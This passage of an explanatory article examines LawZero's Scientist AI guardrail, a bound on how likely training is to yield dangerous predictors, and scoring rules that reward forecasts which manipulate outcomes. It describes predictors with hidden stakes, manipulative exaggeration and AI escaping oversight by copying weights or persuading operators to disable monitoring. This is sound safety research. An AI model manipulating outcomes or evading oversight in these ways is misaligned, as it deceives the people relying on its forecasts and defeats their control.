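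They think this construction is enough to satisfy the ban, but they haven't analysed whether it also satisfies consequence-invariance. Ordinary training might well satisfy the ban without being invariant. For example, a network could learn faster about Ashby than about Barton just because of how it encodes the two names. The developers would have rewarded no consequences, but the updates would still differ between two equivalent futures.

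The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't privately record what it told depositors last week and build on it. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a further mitigation, but it is a modest one. The scaffold may include a history of earlier questions in a new one. The same weights also produce every answer, so a network that always answers 0.97 will do so in a thousand towns without needing any memory.

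### The bank run under this design

Suppose a newspaper asks the system for the probability of a run on the bank. The scaffold has the predictor estimate what would happen if the system released each of several possible forecasts, or none, instead of passing on the predictor's first answer. Assume that depositors who hear nothing stay as calm as those who read a low forecast.

| Released forecast | Probability of a run | Forecast still correct? |
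|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | No |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | Yes |

The scaffold keeps the two fixed points, 0.2 and 0.97. One of the audited criteria Bengio and colleagues suggest is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. If the designers have named a bank run as the harm, that forecast is 0.2.

As a separate check, the guardrail compares the risk of harm after a release with the risk after silence, using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A run has log-odds of about −1.39 after silence and 3.48 after a forecast of 0.97, an increase of 4.86. If the increase were limited to 1, the guardrail would block the forecast of 0.97 but allow one of 0.2, which does not increase the risk.

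The result depends on what happens when the forecast is withheld. If depositors took silence as a sign of trouble and ran with probability 0.97, releasing a forecast of 0.97 would add no risk, and the guardrail would allow it. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and they say cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis.

The choice is harder when no forecast is correct, as with the regulator who rescues a bank whenever the published chance of collapse is at least 0.5. A rescue cuts the actual chance from 0.8 to 0.1. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could then release the forecast that comes closest to being correct. Here that would be a number just under 0.5, such as 0.499, which is about 0.3 too low. The regulator would do nothing, and the bank would collapse with probability 0.8. The guardrail would not block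 this forecast if the regulator also does nothing when there is no forecast. Publishing 0.5 would trigger the rescue, but that number is 0.4 too high. To prevent the likely collapse, the scaffold would therefore have to give up accuracy and publish a chance of at least 0.5, even though it has calculated that the chance after a rescue is a fifth of that or less.

### Where the stake has gone

It is easy to overlook how much depends on the scaffold in the bank run case, because almost everyone would prefer a forecast of 0.2 to one of 0.97. Bengio mentions elections as another case in the interview. If voters trust the system enough to back whichever candidate it names, it can name either one and be right. Suppose the two correct forecasts of one candidate's chances are 0.3 and 0.8. A guardrail against bank runs or cyberattacks would not help choose between them. Fornasiere and colleagues would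 pick 0.3, the less committal forecast. Their rule takes no account of who wins, yet here it would give that candidate's opponent a large advantage.

LawZero's design therefore moves this decision from the predictor to the scaffold. Bengio accepts that the guardrail is "a kind of agentic thing", because it decides what to release and has the goal of avoiding dangerous actions. The advantage is that an auditor can read a rule for choosing the forecast with the lower risk of harm, test it on invented cases and have it changed. A preference hidden among billions of weights is much harder to find, let alone correct.

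Auditing the rule is not enough, because the scaffold gets its estimates of harm from the predictor. If those estimates are skewed, even a sensible rule will lead to bad choices. Designers must also decide what counts as harm and how much extra risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues regard the choice of harmful event as a very difficult normative question and don't try to settle it. In the interview, Bengio says society should set the limit on risk.

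The system's designers and owners will have their own stakes. A bank that owned the scaffold could instruct it to release whatever forecast hurt a competitor, and an honest predictor would help by identifying that forecast. Bengio thinks a small group of people using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an unintended loss of control over AI, which he now sees a way to prevent.

LawZero also wants to build agents on the same principles, in which the parts around the predictor would decide much more. Such an agent would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and use those estimates to choose what to do. Bengio plans to train the part that proposes actions and the guardrail together in one network, so that the proposals do not exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He expects the same kind of mathematics to apply, but the safety argument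 he and his colleagues published in 2026 does not cover agents built on the predictor.

### From a proposal to a working system

Bengio and colleagues credit the design to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio and others published in February 2025. In it, they asked whether a "Scientist AI" could offer a safer path than building ever more capable agents. In the interview, recorded before the 2026 paper came out, Bengio says he had spent about eight months turning his intuitions into precise conditions. He says that in earlier talks he had put too much emphasis on the predictor's lack of agency, which left listeners wondering how it could help in a world where people want agents.

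The paper followed in June 2026, and Bengio and colleagues revised it in July. On LawZero's web page for the paper, they write that the predictor "has no stake" in which outcomes its predictions bring about, but in the text dated July 14 they write that it "is given no stake". The second wording is more accurate, because the training requirements concern what developers give the network and cannot guarantee what it ends up with.

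LawZero announced the paper on July 2 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which says the predictor could monitor other AI systems and help researchers generate hypotheses. By September, several AI agents had broken into real computer systems during tests. Lu and Bengio's article, published that month, presents the predictor as one safeguard alongside limits on what agents can access, independent checks and monitoring.

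So far the published case is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for preparing the data but doesn't include a finished algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that they plan to test each component at increasing scales. Lu and Bengio give no test results for the predictor.

Bengio describes two kinds of experiment in the interview. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing language model using LawZero's objective and data. Bengio hopes this further training will steadily improve the model's scores on tests of deception without a loss of ability.

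Measuring ability has already proved difficult. LawZero found that most of the openly available models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training, whatever the training data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a drop in scores after such training would not show that LawZero's method makes a model less capable.

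At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and Bengio expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. He thinks that is enough for a proof of concept, but training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. Adapting an existing model would be much cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee, which assumes that training starts from random weights. Random weights are very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by chance.

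## The case that harmful predictors are rare

In practice, training stops before it reaches the Bayesian posterior, so LawZero needs a reason to think the predictors where training could stop are safe too. Bengio and colleagues argue that causing a serious harm that is hard to bring about would take many errors that fit together, and that only a tiny share of predictors make such errors, whatever their overall accuracy. Training could still end at one of these predictors if something guided it there, but they think nothing would, because the developers never reward a network for what its answers bring about.

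### Errors that have to fit together

A harmful answer reaches the public only if the guardrail lets it through. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause a harm the designers have specified, so the guardrail withholds it. The answer would be released only if the predictor badly underestimated the chance of harm.

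One such underestimate might be enough to help a poisoner. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that require many wrong guardrail estimates or very large errors. Their examples include a system that escapes human oversight, by copying its weights to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring, and a system that concentrates money, computing power or political influence in one party's hands. Either would probably take a long series of answers. Since the guardrail checks each answer, the predictor would have to underestimate the risk repeatedly and keep its other answers consistent with whatever made the released ones look safe.

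In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares such a plan to a game of Go. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a network to report what it knows.) Suppose only one move in a hundred is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player needs about 100 such moves to win. A player who moves at random will find them all with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio measures agency by the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, here about 664 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of random players, or random predictors, that would achieve the result.

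Yet computers play Go better than any human, even though winning strategies are just as rare among programs that move at random, because developers trained the programs by rewarding them for winning. Accuracy is rare in the same way. Someone who guesses will answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions correctly with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, but a network trained on the answers may get nearly all of them right. So rarity doesn't prevent training from producing something it rewards. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They say that reliably finding something so rare takes a signal of how close one is, and their safety argument depends on withholding that signal.

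### A chatbot and its guardrail

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the argument with a mental-health chatbot. The predictor acts as a guardrail, checking the chatbot's replies before users see them. The harm in the example is severe psychological damage to a certain number of users who were healthy at the start. A single bad reply would probably not cause this. The chatbot would have to make each user more vulnerable over a long period, and the guardrail would have to let through the replies that did so.

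Suppose this takes 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users, so the guardrail must wrongly pass 10,000 replies. Suppose also that, among predictors with the same loss, 1% would make any particular one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is

(10⁻²)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the calculated share depends heavily on that assumption. One network judges all 10,000 replies, and the users may well receive similar ones. If a predictor that errs with one user makes the same errors with everyone else, only 100 errors are independent, and the share rises to 10⁻²⁰⁰. If all the errors come from a single misunderstanding, such as mistaking growing isolation for healthy independence, the share is 1%. We can therefore infer little about how rare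 harmful predictors are from the number of errors a harm requires, unless we also know how many separate faults would produce those errors.

### Comparing predictors with the same loss

The theorem requires the designers to name a harmful event, H, and set a limit, A_safe, on the extra risk they will accept. The extra risk from a predictor Q is the log-odds of H when Q runs behind the guardrail, minus the log-odds of H when the system withholds every answer. Q is dangerous if this difference exceeds A_safe. For example, if H has a 1 in 1,000 chance when the system withholds every answer and A_safe is 1, Q is dangerous if it raises that chance above about 2.7 in 1,000.

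This definition concerns effects and not motives. The predictor may underestimate harm because of a hidden aim or because of an ordinary blind spot.

Bengio and colleagues compare predictors that are about equally accurate. They divide the range of possible losses into narrow bands of equal width and ask what share of the predictors in each band is dangerous. Showing that dangerous predictors are rare among networks with random weights would be no use, because nearly all of those networks are hopelessly inaccurate, unlike a trained network.

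We can picture an archive of networks with random weights, so large that some of them are accurate by luck. The developers divide the archive into bands by loss and calculate the share of dangerous networks in each. R_shell is the largest of these shares. If the worst band has 3 dangerous networks in every 10,000, R_shell is 0.0003.

Training may favour some networks in a band over others, so the dangerous share among trained networks can differ from the share in the archive. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band, at any step. If training can at most double that share, C_bad is 2.

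### The theorem and its proof

Bengio and colleagues prove that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof adds up the bands. Write P_t for probabilities after t steps of training, and P_start for probabilities under the random starting weights. Every predictor is in exactly one band B, so

P_t(dangerous) = Σ P_t(dangerous | B) P_t(B).

By the definition of C_bad, P_t(dangerous | B) is at most C_bad × P_start(dangerous | B). By the definition of R_shell, P_start(dangerous | B) is at most R_shell. Substituting both gives

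P_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ P_t(B),

and the last sum is 1, because the probabilities of all the bands add up to 1.

The table has three bands, with invented numbers.

| Loss band | Dangerous share at random start | Largest share if training at most doubles it | Trained networks in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Middle | 3 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 20% |
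| Low | 2 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 70% |

Weighting each band by the trained networks in it gives a probability of at most 4.2 in 10,000. The theorem gives a slightly looser bound of 2 × 3, or 6 in 10,000, and would give the same figure even if training moved every network into the low band. Training is meant to reduce the loss, and the theorem allows it to move any number of networks from one band to another. The bound can rise only if training favours some networks over others within the same band.

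The proof is simple algebra, so the strength of the bound depends on the sizes of R_shell and C_bad. Bengio and colleagues formally require only that C_bad is finite, which is a weak condition. Even if R_shell is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, a C_bad of 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁹ makes the bound 0.1. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number in practice.

The bound can also be much too pessimistic, because it multiplies the worst share by the worst multiplier even if they come from different bands. Suppose dangerous networks are 1 in 1,000 networks in a high-loss band, where training at most doubles their share, and 1 in a billion in a low-loss band, where training could multiply their share by 1,000. The dangerous share is then at most 2 in 1,000 in both bands, but the theorem's bound is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, which rules out nothing.

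### Why both numbers might be small

To argue that R_shell is small, Bengio and colleagues start from the fact that predictors in one band have about the same total disagreement with the posterior but can disagree with it in countless ways. One may be slightly wrong about everything, while another may be badly wrong about medieval trade or the weather in Peru. Most such errors have nothing to do with the chatbot's users. To be dangerous, a predictor must err on the right questions and in the right direction while remaining accurate enough elsewhere to stay in the band.

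They offer this as a structural argument and say that they have not established it formally for any particular harm.

The argument that C_bad is small relies on the ban on rewarding consequences. Under that ban, gradient descent gets no direct information about which networks would let the chatbot harm its users. It could favour those networks only if they happened to share some other property that training favours, such as learning quickly or giving unusually coherent answers. Bengio and colleagues call this accidental information about where the dangerous predictors are, and they expect there to be little of it.

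It is reasonable to expect harmful predictors to be rare if harmful errors have no common cause. This expectation is less convincing if a property that helps a network predict well also tends to give it an aim, because training for accuracy would then favour that property. The theorem allows for this possibility only through a larger C_bad.

### A finer bound

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues split the bound into four terms, separately for each band. In slightly simplified notation, the dangerous share of a band after training is at most

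exp(K_train + K_start + ln N − dΨ).

A negative exponent makes the share of harmful predictors small. The last term, dΨ, reduces this share, and each of the other terms can partly offset that reduction.

The number d is roughly how many independent ways predictors in the band can differ. It may be close to the number of questions they can answer. Ψ measures how much each of these dimensions adds to the rarity of harmful predictors.

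N is the number of error patterns that could lead to the harm. The proof sums their probabilities, so a thousand equally rare patterns add ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the exponent.

K_start corrects for the starting weights, because the basic calculation assumes that predictors are spread evenly across the band, and real randomly initialized networks may be more concentrated on harmful patterns. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the correction could even strengthen the case that harmful predictors are rare. If a network starts with all its answers near 0.5, it is far from the confident judgments of safety that a harmful plan would need.

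That would be true of a guardrail that blocked everything above a fixed level of risk, but the guardrail in LawZero's design compares the risk after releasing an output with the risk after silence. An untrained network that puts both risks at about 0.5 estimates almost no increase, so the guardrail would block nothing. If it were guarding a harmful chatbot, such a network could count as dangerous, and networks like it could fill the highest loss bands. R_shell would then be large even if dangerous networks were very rare in the bands where training ends. The finer bound handles this case better because it treats each band separately.

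K_train measures how much training could increase the share of dangerous networks through the information it responds to, including the size of the gradients, the remaining errors and the curvature of the loss. Suppose dangerous networks are one in a million of a band but one in a thousand of those with unusually steep gradients. If training ended only at networks with such gradients, it would multiply the dangerous share by 1,000, so K_train would be about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Bengio and colleagues cautiously use the worst case over all such properties. They also assume that training favours one network over another within a band only through these properties.

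### A million dimensions

The simplest case gives an idea of how large dΨ could be. We can picture a predictor's errors as an arrow from the posterior's answers to the predictor's answers, with one component for each of d questions. All the arrows in a band have about the same length. If they point in every direction equally often, and m of the components matter to the harm, then those m components account on average for m/d of an arrow's squared length.

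If d = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, the average share is 0.001. With so many components, the shares cluster tightly around that average, with a standard deviation of less than 5% of it. Suppose a predictor is dangerous only if the share reaches 0.01. That is ten times the average, so it is almost impossible.

Bengio and colleagues state the bound as

exp(−(d/2) × D(0.01 ‖ 0.001)), where D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

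Here D is about 0.01407, and multiplying it by 500,000 gives 7,033. The bound is therefore about e⁻⁷⁰³³.

However, the printed formula has the two arguments of D in the wrong order, which makes the bound too strong. In a smaller case, with d = 1,000 and m = 1, the formula gives a probability of at most 0.0009 that the share reaches 0.01, but the true probability is about 0.0015. The correct bound for this distribution uses D(0.001 ‖ 0.01), which is about 0.00674. In the larger case this gives e⁻³³⁶⁹, which still has more than 1,400 zeros after the decimal point.

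After the correction, smaller values of the other terms are enough to make the bound uninformative. Bengio and colleagues expect K_train and ln N to be at most proportional to m, but do not estimate the proportion. Suppose K_start is zero. If K_train and ln N are each equal to m, they add 2,000 to the exponent and the bound is e⁻¹³⁶⁹. If they are each 1.7 times m, they add 3,400 and the bound is greater than 1, so it rules out nothing. A large number of dimensions is therefore not enough to show that harmful predictors are rare, even in this idealized case.

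The assumption that errors point in every direction equally often is a bigger problem. A network is likely to be least accurate where it has the least data, and a record of ordinary life contains few catastrophes. Errors about dangerous situations may also add little to the training loss, because such situations rarely come up. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful predictors might not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. If the 1,000 relevant components typically held 1% of the squared error instead of 0.1%, about half the predictors in the band would be dangerous.

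### If training goes all the way

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. Let a_H(Q) be the extra risk from running Q behind the guardrail. As training continues and the predictor Q_t approaches the posterior Pₙ,

lim a_H(Q_t) = a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe.

If training converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the trained system eventually becomes safe too. This argument doesn't need loss bands. But it doesn't apply to a network that stops training early, as all real networks do, and it doesn't rule out dangerous predictors during training. The main theorem is meant to cover these cases.

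The limit result also depends on what it means to approach the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that the share of questions with a sizeable error shrinks towards zero, weighting each question by how often it comes up in use. Confident mistakes then become rare too, because they are sizeable errors. For example, an answer below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1 is off by more than 0.05. But some unusual questions may still get confidently wrong answers, and an attacker could look for them.

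For a guardrail, a confident wrong prediction is much worse than an uncertain one. In his talk, Bengio says that his approach doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network might encode that something is true and still output an uncertain answer. He argues that the approach is good enough for safety, because a cautious guardrail can withhold an answer whenever the predictor is uncertain about the harm. The guardrail needs to rely on the predictor only when the predictor is confident that the risk is low.

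LawZero concludes in its July announcement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is true of the predictor if the posterior is safe, since getting closer to the posterior then improves both. But the guardrail still makes the system less useful, because it would also block the answer for a toxicologist with a good reason to ask about the procedure in LawZero's example.

### What the argument assumes

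Bengio and colleagues require that R_shell and C_bad be small, that the developers obey the ban on rewarding consequences, and that nobody has rigged the prior or the record.

They also assume that the honest posterior is safe behind the guardrail. The theorem's proof doesn't use this assumption, but the bound would be useless without it. If the posterior were dangerous by a clear margin, predictors very close to it would normally be dangerous too. The lowest loss band would then consist almost entirely of dangerous predictors, and R_shell would be close to 1.

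The guardrail doesn't guarantee this safety, because it checks one answer at a time. Suppose it allows each answer to raise the log-odds of harm by up to 0.1, and the increases add up. Fifty answers could then raise the log-odds by 5, which would increase the probability of a harm from 0.01% to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget and dividing it among the answers. If the total were 1 and the system gave 1,000 answers, each could use 0.001. They leave open whether the budget should reset with each conversation.

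The posterior might favour a sinister explanation of the data, such as a hidden agent who has arranged the evidence, but Bengio and colleagues argue that it can include a model of such an agent without being one. If the evidence supported that explanation, an honest predictor would give a high probability to the harms the agent would cause, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. The loss would penalize a network that gave the agent a high probability but reported low risks, because its reports would depart from the posterior.

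The predictor must also use words to mean what its designers mean by them. If it used "severe harm" to mean only physical injury, it could let through all of the chatbot's manipulative replies and still be accurate by its own definition. Bengio and colleagues expect the many uses of a word across the record to keep its meaning from drifting. Bengio said after his talk that he has arguments against such drift but cannot completely rule it out. He suggested testing for it by comparing the predictor's usage with that of an ordinary language model.

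The argument also covers only one predictor at a time. If several interact, for example by checking one another's answers, their errors could combine in ways that the theorem doesn't address. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Preferences that do no named harm

If the designers lower the limit A_safe, the predictors that stay within it are safer, but more predictors count as dangerous, so the probability of getting a dangerous one may rise. The designers must also specify the harm in advance, and the theorem doesn't cover anything they leave out.

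The theorem therefore doesn't show that training produces a predictor without a stake. Suppose a predictor shades its election forecasts by a point or two in favour of incumbents because this helps them win. That predictor has a stake in the elections, but it isn't dangerous by the designers' definition if they named only escape from human oversight as the harm and the shading doesn't make escape more likely.

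Such a preference may not be rare, either. If 1 in 100 random networks favoured incumbents in this way, it would amount to fewer than 7 bits on Bengio's scale, compared with 664 for the game of Go. The designers could add an unfair advantage for incumbents to their list of harms and set the limit low enough to include the shading. But then at least 1% of the networks in at least one loss band would count as dangerous. Because C_bad cannot be less than 1, the theorem could never put the probability of getting such a predictor below 1%.

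## The case that scoring creates a stake in the outcome

Oesterheld and colleagues attribute the danger to scoring. They imagine an expert, human or machine, that knows how people will react to each possible forecast and picks the forecast with the best expected score. Such an expert has a stake in making events predictable, even without a hidden aim or an accident of training. On this view, the remedy is to change how people score forecasts or which ones they score.

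### Why the bank run scores better

The bank has two correct forecasts, 0.2 and 0.97, and neither incurs a penalty for misreporting. The expected Brier loss is therefore just the uncertainty term, q(1 − q), where q is the actual probability of a run. That is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if the predictor forecasts 0.2, and 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029 if it forecasts 0.97. A predictor that minimizes its expected loss will therefore forecast 0.97. Across a thousand towns with such a bank, its expected total loss will be about 29 instead of 160.

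The logarithmic score gives the same ranking, with expected losses of 0.50 for the low forecast and 0.13 for the high one.

This predictor's stake is in getting the probability of a run close to 0 or 1, whichever is easier, and not in causing runs as such. If calm depositors caused a run with probability 0.01 instead of 0.2, a forecast of 0.01 would have an expected loss of only 0.0099, and the same predictor would keep the depositors calm. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats an illustration from earlier work that dead people are more predictable than living ones.

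### An exaggeration that pays for itself

The predictor in the bank example at least tells the truth, since 0.97 is correct once released. In other cases a false forecast scores best. Suppose a widely read forecast that a film will make a profit draws in cinemas and audiences, so that the actual chance is

f(p) = 0.4 + 0.3p.

The only correct forecast is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.571. But the expected Brier loss is

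(0.7p − 0.4)² + (0.4 + 0.3p)(0.6 − 0.3p) = 0.4 − 0.5p + 0.4p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.625. The film's actual chance is then 0.5875, so the best-scoring forecast is 0.0375 too high. The predictor pays a penalty of 0.0014 for this error, but the extra publicity makes the film's success a little less uncertain, which saves 0.0026.

A small exaggeration nearly always pays. Close to the correct forecast, the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the uncertainty term changes in direct proportion to it. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

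p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of f, or how strongly the forecast moves the actual chance. For the film, this is 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375. The error disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if the best report is exactly ½.

A modest influence can produce a large error. If the film's chance of success were 0.55 + 0.3p, where p is the forecast, a forecast of about 0.786 would be correct, but a forecast of 1 would score best. The predictor would forecast certain success when the actual chance was 0.85.

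Hudson gives a medical example with higher stakes. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. As with the bank that a regulator might rescue, no forecast would turn out to be correct. A predictor that minimizes its expected Brier loss will report exactly 70%, because its expected loss is then 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for a forecast slightly above the threshold. A 70% forecast is just low enough to prevent the extra care, so nine in ten of these patients will die.

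### Choosing a forecast or fitting one

A predictor can use the Brier loss without choosing forecasts for their effects. Suppose it starts by giving every film of this kind a 0.5 chance of making a profit. It finds that 55% of them do, so it forecasts 0.55 for the next batch. Its next forecasts are 0.565 and 0.5695, and it eventually settles at 0.571, the correct forecast. Each round cuts the distance to that value by 70%. A predictor that started at 0.625 would also end up at 0.571, because it would see only 58.75% of the films make a profit and lower its forecast.

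This learner takes the observed success rate as given and moves its forecast towards it. The exaggerating predictor compares forecasts along with the outcomes each would produce. Both use the same scoring rule, so knowing the rule isn't enough to tell whether a trained system will manipulate events.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures lead to correct or nearly correct forecasts because they give little or no weight to the forecast's own effect on the outcome. Gradient descent works this way, under suitable conditions, if it holds the outcome fixed at each step. So does a prediction market, in which traders bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast, if each trader has little effect on the price. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that stop-gradients, which LawZero also uses to keep training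 from following a forecast's effects, lead to forecasts that are correct given their own effects.

Hudson lists ways a predictor could come to choose forecasts for their effects even if developers avoid tracing the loss through people's reactions. A network might learn to search for the answer with the best expected score, or developers and customers might favour the models with the best record on live events. A model trained only on history might also start to use its influence once it is in a setting where it has some.

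### What better scoring rules can achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one correct forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Moreover, if the reaction function is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the best-scoring forecast is correct with probability zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

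They also limit how large the error can be. For the Brier loss and a single yes-or-no event, the error is at most half the steepest slope of f. If that slope is 0.3, the limit is 0.15, which is the error in the example of the film declared a certain success. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain from misreporting and won't be far wrong. But the bound sets no limit in the bank run example, because the actual probability jumps at 0.5, which makes the slope there infinite.

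For yes-or-no events, designers can make the error as small as they like by choosing a different scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose penalty for a misreport grows exponentially with the probability. If the designers know the slope is at most 0.3 and want errors of no more than 0.01, they can make the penalty for a small error proportional to e³⁰ᵖ. The predictor will then give the first film a chance of 0.586, and the film's actual chance will be 0.576.

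The drawback is that this rule rewards accuracy far more for some probabilities than for others. It penalizes a small error about 148 times as heavily near ⅔ as near ½. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has this defect, which they compare to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another. An AI trained this way might be much worse at predicting in the range where errors carry small penalties.

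The exponential rule also gives the predictor a preference among correct forecasts, because it always favours the highest. The predictor would forecast the bank run even if the probability of a run were only 0.01 when depositors stayed calm. Designers could reverse the rule to favour the lowest, and the predictor would then forecast 0.2. But if someone asked it for the probability that the bank would *avoid* a run, the correct answers would be 0.8 and 0.03. The reversed rule would favour 0.03, and depositors who read that answer would panic.

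Even this partial solution fails when there are three or more possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper scoring rule then allows errors of at least a certain size, and that this size grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when the influence is small.

A simulation of 1,000 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes, tested how large the errors might be in practice. It used a score equivalent to the Brier loss, and the actual probabilities in each world depended linearly on the forecast. The results cover 948 worlds, because 52 runs took more than two minutes and were stopped. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the actual probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to wrongly moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the worlds the distance was more than 0.138.

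Forecasts strongly influenced events in these simulated worlds. The published figures imply that, on average, changing a forecast could shift the actual probabilities by up to about 0.56 times as much. Few forecasters have that much influence, so the simulation is better evidence about a trusted, widely used AI than about an ordinary analyst.

Scoring rules that aren't proper may deter manipulation better if people can audit the forecaster. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts. Strictly proper rules still fail to deter manipulation in this model, but Chan constructs a simple class of rules that deters it.

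### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke keep the usual scoring rules but change which answers receive a score. Their counterfactual oracle works with random "erasures". When an erasure occurs, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer against it. When there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

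R = I × S(outcome, answer),

where S is a proper score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer cannot influence anything. In the bank example, it therefore does best by reporting 0.2, assuming that depositors who hear nothing stay calm. Armstrong and O'Rorke designed the scheme for an oracle that actually maximizes reward and is clever enough to manipulate anyone. The scheme removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate people, as long as it cannot deceive the automatic scorer.

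An oracle that learns only from erased answers needs many questions. If one answer in every 100 is erased, it needs a million questions to get 10,000 scored examples. Users also go without an answer each time, which can do harm. If the intensive care unit used such an oracle, every erasure would leave a patient with ordinary care. If this happened to 100 patients of the type in Hudson's example, about 90 would die instead of 20.

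The users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. A machine must also be able to settle each question. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tries the treatment when an erasure occurs.

The oracle's answers can be useful as warnings but misleading as forecasts. Suppose it predicts that 90% of the patients in intensive care will die. The unit responds with extra care, and 20% die. The prediction was wrong by 70 percentage points, but it alerted the doctors to the danger. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about risks in general, since people who ask about future dangers hope to prove the answer wrong. It also describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the model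 the system uses for planning, so users would not lose any answers.

The 90% figure doesn't help a hospital manager who needs to know how many patients will survive. The experiment with 26 fictional companies had the same limitation. The oracle's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. The companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25 when the forecasts went unread, and publication raised them by 30%. Even a perfectly trained oracle would therefore have a root mean squared error of about 4.4 on published forecasts.

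Armstrong and O'Rorke also propose an oracle that may only choose from a short list of safe answers. This prevents it from writing an elaborate manipulative message, but a plain "yes" can still start a bank run. They acknowledge that this design works worst when naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely.

### One forecast for each decision

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each decision people might make. The intensive care unit would ask for the chance of death with ordinary care and with extra care. The right answers are 90% and 20%, and they stay right whatever the doctors decide. LawZero's method is to ask what would follow each possible release, not each possible decision.

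This works if the forecast affects the patients only through the doctors' decision. It would fail if a gloomy forecast also discouraged the nurses. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that if we know only which things can cause which, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

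But the doctors can check only the forecast for the care they actually give. If the predictor is honest, they choose extra care, and the predictor's expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely claims that extra care would raise the chance of death to 95%, they give ordinary care and never test that claim. The predictor is then scored on its honest forecast of 90% for ordinary care, which has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

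Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. When a single expert advises someone who always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that honesty is the expert's best policy. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, so it gives no extra points when patients live rather than die. Hudson wants to keep symmetry because without it designers must specify which outcomes they prefer, and doing that fully is one of the hard problems of AI safety.

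Boeken and colleagues extend the impossibility result to cases where nobody knows how decisions will respond to forecasts. Suppose a decision-maker takes the less predictable action when the forecasts are about right, and the more predictable one when they are wrong enough. The expert can then gain by giving a false forecast even for the action the decision-maker takes.

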